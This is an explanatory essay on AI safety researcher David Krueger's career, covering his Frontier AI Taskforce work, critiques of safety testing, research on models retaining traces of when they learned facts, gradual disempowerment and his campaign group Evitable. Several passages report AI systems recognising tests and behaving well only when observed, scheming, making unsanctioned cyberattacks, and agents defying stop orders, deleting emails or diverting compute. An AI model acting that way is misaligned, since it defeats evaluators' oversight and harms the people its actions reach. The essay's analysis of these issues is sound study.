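Accounts of Krueger's position differ. In that first report, dated 7 September, Hogarth named Yarin Gal of Oxford as research director and wrote that Krueger "will be working with the Taskforce as it scopes its research programme" before an international summit in November. Computer Weekly called this a consultative role. But by 1 November Krueger was describing himself to the University of Cambridge as "a research director in the Frontier AI Taskforce", and his CV lists that title from September to December 2023. In a later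 blog post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he calls himself "a founding research director" and Gal the other.

In the *third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) thanked Krueger for "a brilliant six months" of help in setting up the organisation and announced that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy. Hogarth did not call Krueger a research director, although in the same paragraph he described another departing colleague, Rumman Chowdhury, as one.

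Krueger probably held the title, since his university published it while he was working there, though he may have begun in a less formal advisory role. The length of his stay is also uncertain. The dates on his CV cover four months, but Hogarth's figure of six would include time before the September announcement, after December, or both. In either case, he helped to found the organisation and left soon after it became permanent.

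He worked on ways to evaluate AI systems to support regulation and other forms of governance. He told the University of Cambridge that technical tests might suit fully trained systems, while open-ended sessions with human testers could sometimes reveal more. He also warned that a new style of prompt might bring out a dangerous ability that earlier tests had missed, and that a system might behave unpredictably once it was trained further on new data or connected to other tools.

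Krueger also worked on the government's discussion paper about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which came out just before the summit and included previously classified information. In an annex, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) drew on more than 50 experts to set out scenarios for AI up to 2030. The office noted that there were still no universally agreed measures of especially dangerous characteristics, and that technical measures alone could not make AI safe. Krueger argued the second point himself in a talk that December, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), and repeated the claim from his thesis that safety is costly and a common good.

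The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November and opened with demonstrations by the Taskforce. According to Hogarth, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI "poses significant risks" and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. The British government also made the Taskforce a longer-term body with a larger mission, the AI Safety Institute, which it later renamed the AI Security Institute. For Krueger the result was mixed. Governments had jointly acknowledged the danger, but the companies had agreed only to testing, and he had long argued for a limit on what anyone may build.

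In the interview with Mattila, more than two years later, he gave two main reasons for leaving. He had not been able to continue his public outreach, and the work, mostly technical research and safety testing, did not seem adequate to the risk. The first reason is consistent with Hogarth's remark about his return to advocacy. In January 2024 he joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most powerful AI systems. He served until June 2025.

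### What safety tests can establish

Krueger told Mattila that safety testing of the kind the institute does "provides false assurances" and will predictably break down. In his introduction, Mattila also reports that Krueger called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", but neither word appears in the published transcript, which is abridged. Krueger was more precise with the Canadian MPs, telling them that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

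In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper one. Testers who get a model to write a working cyberattack know that it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may not have found the right prompt, tool or extra training. Barnett and Thiergart add that tests cannot reliably forecast the abilities of future models or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation long pessimistic about AI, yet they are somewhat less critical of testing than Krueger is. They think evaluators can, with enough effort, assess certain risks of people misusing a model.

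Testing is also difficult when a model can recognise a test, because a model that behaves well only under observation would pass. Krueger mentioned a recent release by Anthropic in which, he said, the company could not evaluate its models properly and was fairly sure they could detect when they were being tested.

In November 2023, Krueger called the science of evaluation immature but considered technical work of this kind urgently needed. By the time he addressed the MPs, he had grown more pessimistic and did not expect any amount of investment to solve safety testing for superintelligent systems in the foreseeable future.

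The institute set itself a more modest task than proving a model safe. Hogarth wrote that it would examine how much a model makes chemical, biological and cyber attacks easier, and whether a model acting semi-autonomously can copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful AI. It would also try to defeat developers' safeguards and study how AI affects individuals and society. He presented the results as a contribution to the evidence on AI's risks, and also wanted the institute to do basic safety research.

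Krueger's criticism therefore applies most strongly to anyone who treats a clean test result as permission to release a model. A body set up largely out of concern about frontier risks also chose to study more ordinary ones, including effects on society, which gives some support to his answer to the distraction objection.

Outside observers also found the methods weak. Henshall's *Time* article *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (2024) reported that governments and companies were relying on tests that were "far from ready". The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that this work has ended up helping the AI companies.

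The institute has also criticised the field. In July 2025 it examined tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute found many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and invited exaggerated interpretations. The institute compared them to studies from the 1970s in which excited researchers misread chimpanzees' use of sign language. Krueger fears that a poor test will miss a danger, whereas these tests might report one that does not exist. If both criticisms are right, even a worrying result needs careful checking before it counts as proof of danger.

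Testing has nevertheless produced specific warnings. In September 2026 the institute, AISI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The comparison between models gives developers and regulators a specific finding to act on. But a later model that made no such attacks in the same simulations might still make them elsewhere, and the incident during the cyber evaluation showed that testing can cause harm if the agents are not properly contained.

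## Return to Montréal and the founding of Evitable, 2024 to 2026

Krueger left Cambridge in September 2024 and in November became an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science and Operations Research at the Université de Montréal. He is a core academic member of Mila, where he trained. He holds a professorship in responsible AI from IVADO, a Montréal research consortium, and in 2025 CIFAR awarded him a chair under Canada's national AI strategy.

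Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, funds Krueger's research on what it calls "semantic test set contamination". Ordinary contamination occurs when a test's questions appear in a model's training data, so the model can score well from memory. The semantic kind presumably involves training material that has the same meaning as the questions but different wording. Schmidt Sciences describes the problem as unstudied and as a threat to tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The project continues Krueger's long-standing interest in what good test scores fail to show.

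### Traces of when a model learned something

He also kept working with Cambridge researchers. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) asked whether a language model retains a trace of when it learned a fact. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people, such as Cleopatra, with invented aliases so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. They divided the aliases into six groups and trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on questions and answers about each group in turn, with five passes per group.

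The researchers then asked the finished model a new kind of question about every alias and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each group, which gave six points. All six fell in the order of training along the direction from the first group's point to the last group's. That direction was roughly the same in separate training runs with different aliases.

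A simple classifier given only the activations could tell first-group aliases from last-group ones more than 90 percent of the time, even for aliases not used in its training. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80 percent.

The trace was hard to erase. After 30 more passes through all six groups shuffled together, the classifier still scored about 63 percent. Retraining on an old group moved it to the recent end of the order, so the trace seems to reflect the latest exposure more than the first, although its survival after shuffling does not quite fit that reading. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of its activations explained little of the effect. In a two-group version, the researchers trained the model itself to name an alias's group, and it was right 79.8 percent of the time on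 aliases left out of that training.

This matters for safety because developers can change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. A model that could distinguish new information from old might recognise such a belief as implanted and resist it. It might also infer what its most recent training rewarded. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise both possibilities as questions for later research. They did not find a model using the trace without special training, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than leading systems. They suggest that developers might one day disguise an implanted belief as something the model learned long ago.

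### Gradual disempowerment

Earlier in 2025, Krueger had returned to the subject of his 2020 paper with Critch, the dangers that remain even if each AI system does what its user wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with five others, argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system plotting to take it. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

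They start by observing that these institutions serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to function, and the authors think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned some too.

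If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and they lose influence as consumers as well. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI might compete for those too. Companies would find it hard to avoid using AI in place of workers, both because of the kind of competition Krueger had described in his thesis and because minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers but not to AI systems. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected to disappear.

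Similar reasoning applies to culture and government. Beliefs that ruined a community have tended to disappear with it, which limited the harm any ideology could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Governments have educated their citizens and given them rights partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less.

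Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, may fail because companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot meet their basic needs, and humanity might die out. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

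Krueger told Mattila that companies run by AI might not serve human interests, even though their shareholders are human. If the richest shareholders are those who let AI make their decisions, he said, then AI is also deciding how to spend their money.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this and similar scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while AI still needed people to direct it, workers would keep much of their bargaining power and the rest of the argument would not follow. Competition does not guarantee progress, since it can make companies want better AI without making better AI possible. Krueger answers the general point in *AI is not inevitable*, the post in which he announced Evitable. He writes that nobody knows how fast AI will improve, and that it is unreasonable to stake everyone's life on its stalling in time. This is a good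 reason to prepare for the scenario, though it does not show that the scenario is likely.

Mattila doubted that AI would spread so completely, since people often resist technology even when it would help them, and a billion people live in extreme poverty with little technology. Krueger replied that people and countries that refuse AI will become weaker and easier to exploit. The least certain step in his argument may be the one from losing influence to losing everything. Voters who had lost their jobs could still vote for a time, and whether they would do so soon enough depends on politics and can't be predicted from the economics. Krueger told Mattila that a bad ending was not certain.

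### Evitable

Krueger founded Evitable in 2025 to inform the public about large-scale risks from AI and organise them in response, and to end the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. The name means "not inevitable". He took leave from his university post for 2026 and stopped accepting new students. Evitable's small early team included a publicist, a communications consultant and a volunteer who had worked at OpenAI.

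Krueger asked for $1.5 million in *Evitable*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund. A month before the appeal closed on 1 February 2026, three donors had offered $5,182, $5,000 of it from one person. These offers are a poor guide to Evitable's total budget, because Krueger was also seeking grants from the Future of Life Institute and from two funds that had supported his Cambridge group. Private donors had tentatively promised another $40,000. One of the Manifund donors thought the number of contributors mattered more to the project's credibility than the amount they gave.

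Evitable planned to spend the first months of 2026 producing explanations of AI risk, testing its messages and getting Krueger into the media. It would then build coalitions with other civil society groups and, in the second half of the year, help make AI a prominent issue in the American midterm elections. It wanted the midterms to serve as a "referendum", "yes or no", on continued development of frontier AI. But people voting in a congressional election choose between candidates and weigh many issues at once, so even a clear swing towards critics of AI would not show that voters wanted development to stop.

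A donor credited Evitable with opinion pieces in USA Today and the Guardian. Krueger has also written for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, and in March 2026 he published a commentary in Fortune. On the podcast For Humanity he argued that the world had less than five years to change course. In August he appeared on the American news programme Democracy Now!, whose *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just don't know how to build it safely. End of story."

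His testimony to the Canadian MPs was part of a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the hearings to ControlAI, a campaign group.

### The case for removing advanced AI chips

In his thesis, Krueger had found it hard to imagine how worldwide coordination would work in practice. By 2026 he was proposing that governments agree to get rid of the advanced chips used for AI, the data centres that house them and the factories that make them.

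The first is that the risk is large. Krueger told Mattila that, on the current trajectory, human extinction is "more likely than not". He had been slightly more tentative in January, writing in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) that it "could be more likely than not". In that essay he expected AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years. In the interviews with Mattila that spring and early summer, he said this would probably happen within four years, with superhuman robots following perhaps four years later or sooner. He gives no calculation for the extinction estimate in either place, so it is best read as a considered personal judgment.

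The proposal does not depend on that figure. In *AI is not inevitable* Krueger writes that "it's the uncertainty that's the really knockdown argument". In his view, a big risk is not worth taking if there is any tolerable way to avoid it. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* similarly argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years would justify removing the chips. This makes the argument harder to refute by disputing the odds, but more dependent on how serious the downsides of removal would be.

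His second premise, as in his 2023 interview with Trazzi, is that research will probably not make superintelligence safe in time. By 2026 he thought the technical problems might take decades to solve, or be effectively unsolvable for the kind of system that companies now build. Solving them would also not be enough if gradual disempowerment is a real danger.

The third premise concerns hardware. In an April 2026 essay, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger writes that there is really only one maker of the most advanced chips, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rebuilding this supply chain elsewhere would probably take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. It adds that a common AI chip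 of 2025, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 and needed the power and cooling of a data centre. Such chips run AI tens to thousands of times better than ordinary processors, which makes it possible to track them without watching everyone's computer.

The last premise is that governments can reach and enforce such an agreement. Krueger cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. He concedes that they have gradually spread, but thinks that preventing something nobody has yet built could attract more political support. He argues that the United States would not have let North Korea build the world's first nuclear weapon.

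The comparison has an important weakness. The established nuclear powers kept their arsenals while trying to stop others from acquiring them, but Krueger is asking the countries that lead in AI to give up their advantage. The United States and China would each have to trust that the other was not continuing in secret. Krueger acknowledges this problem and says leaders should be "talking around the clock" about how to solve it.

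### Feasibility, state power and polarisation

Many people tell Krueger that the plan is unrealistic. A reader of the online post *Stop AI* called it "basically impossible" and feared that dismantling the supply chain would do enough damage to stop technological progress. Krueger answers that the obstacles are political rather than technical, and that the plan is common sense for anyone who accepts the risk and sees no better alternative. He told Mattila that people would keep their consumer devices and lose only "AI computers". This probably understates what they would lose, because TSMC's most advanced factories also make processors for phones and laptops, and closing them would hold back those products too.

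Other campaigners for a halt want to preserve more, including Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Thiergart also work. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes to stop dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe uses of AI. The public would give up less under this plan, but powerful chips would stay in use, and governments would have to keep checking what people did with them.

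In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* that Krueger found such calls "very, very welcome" but did not think the plans went far or fast enough. He wanted "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".

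Mattila worried mainly that enforcement would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. Krueger shares some of this concern and uses it to argue for his own plan. He rejects the policy he calls "let it rip", under which everyone uses AI freely and hopes that it is aligned. Enforcing a rule that people must stay in charge of decisions would require the state to monitor every computer, because AI is software that someone can run at home. He calls this "lock it down" and considers it both dangerous and likely to fail. He says removing the chips avoids having to choose between these policies, because a few large facilities are much easier to control than billions of computers.

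That works only as long as powerful AI needs those facilities. If researchers learned to build it on ordinary computers, governments would face the same choice again. Krueger wants to use the time gained to settle the technical and social questions, but he thinks the technical ones could take decades. The longer they take, the longer the hardware restrictions would have to last, and the more likely somebody would be to find a way around them.

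In its appeal for funds, Evitable said the most likely ways it might do damage included causing harmful political polarisation and hurting the reputation of AI safety researchers. It promised to check facts carefully, avoid hyperbole and politically coded language, and seek political balance in its hiring, funding and media work.

Krueger's Fortune commentary, *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), is hard to reconcile with the promise about hyperbole. Krueger describes three incidents from the preceding weeks. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails despite her orders to stop, and a third, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. He concludes from these incidents that the debate over whether AI might turn against people "can now be laid to rest". He warns of a "Terminator-style scenario"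 and suggests that prosecutors consider charging developers with endangerment.

The incidents are evidence that agents sometimes act against instructions, which is worrying, but they do not show how often this happens or why. Krueger admits that nobody knows why the third agent mined cryptocurrency. The article may persuade readers who already fear AI, but it gives sceptics an easy reason to dismiss him, and Evitable needs some sceptics' support to avoid becoming a partisan cause.
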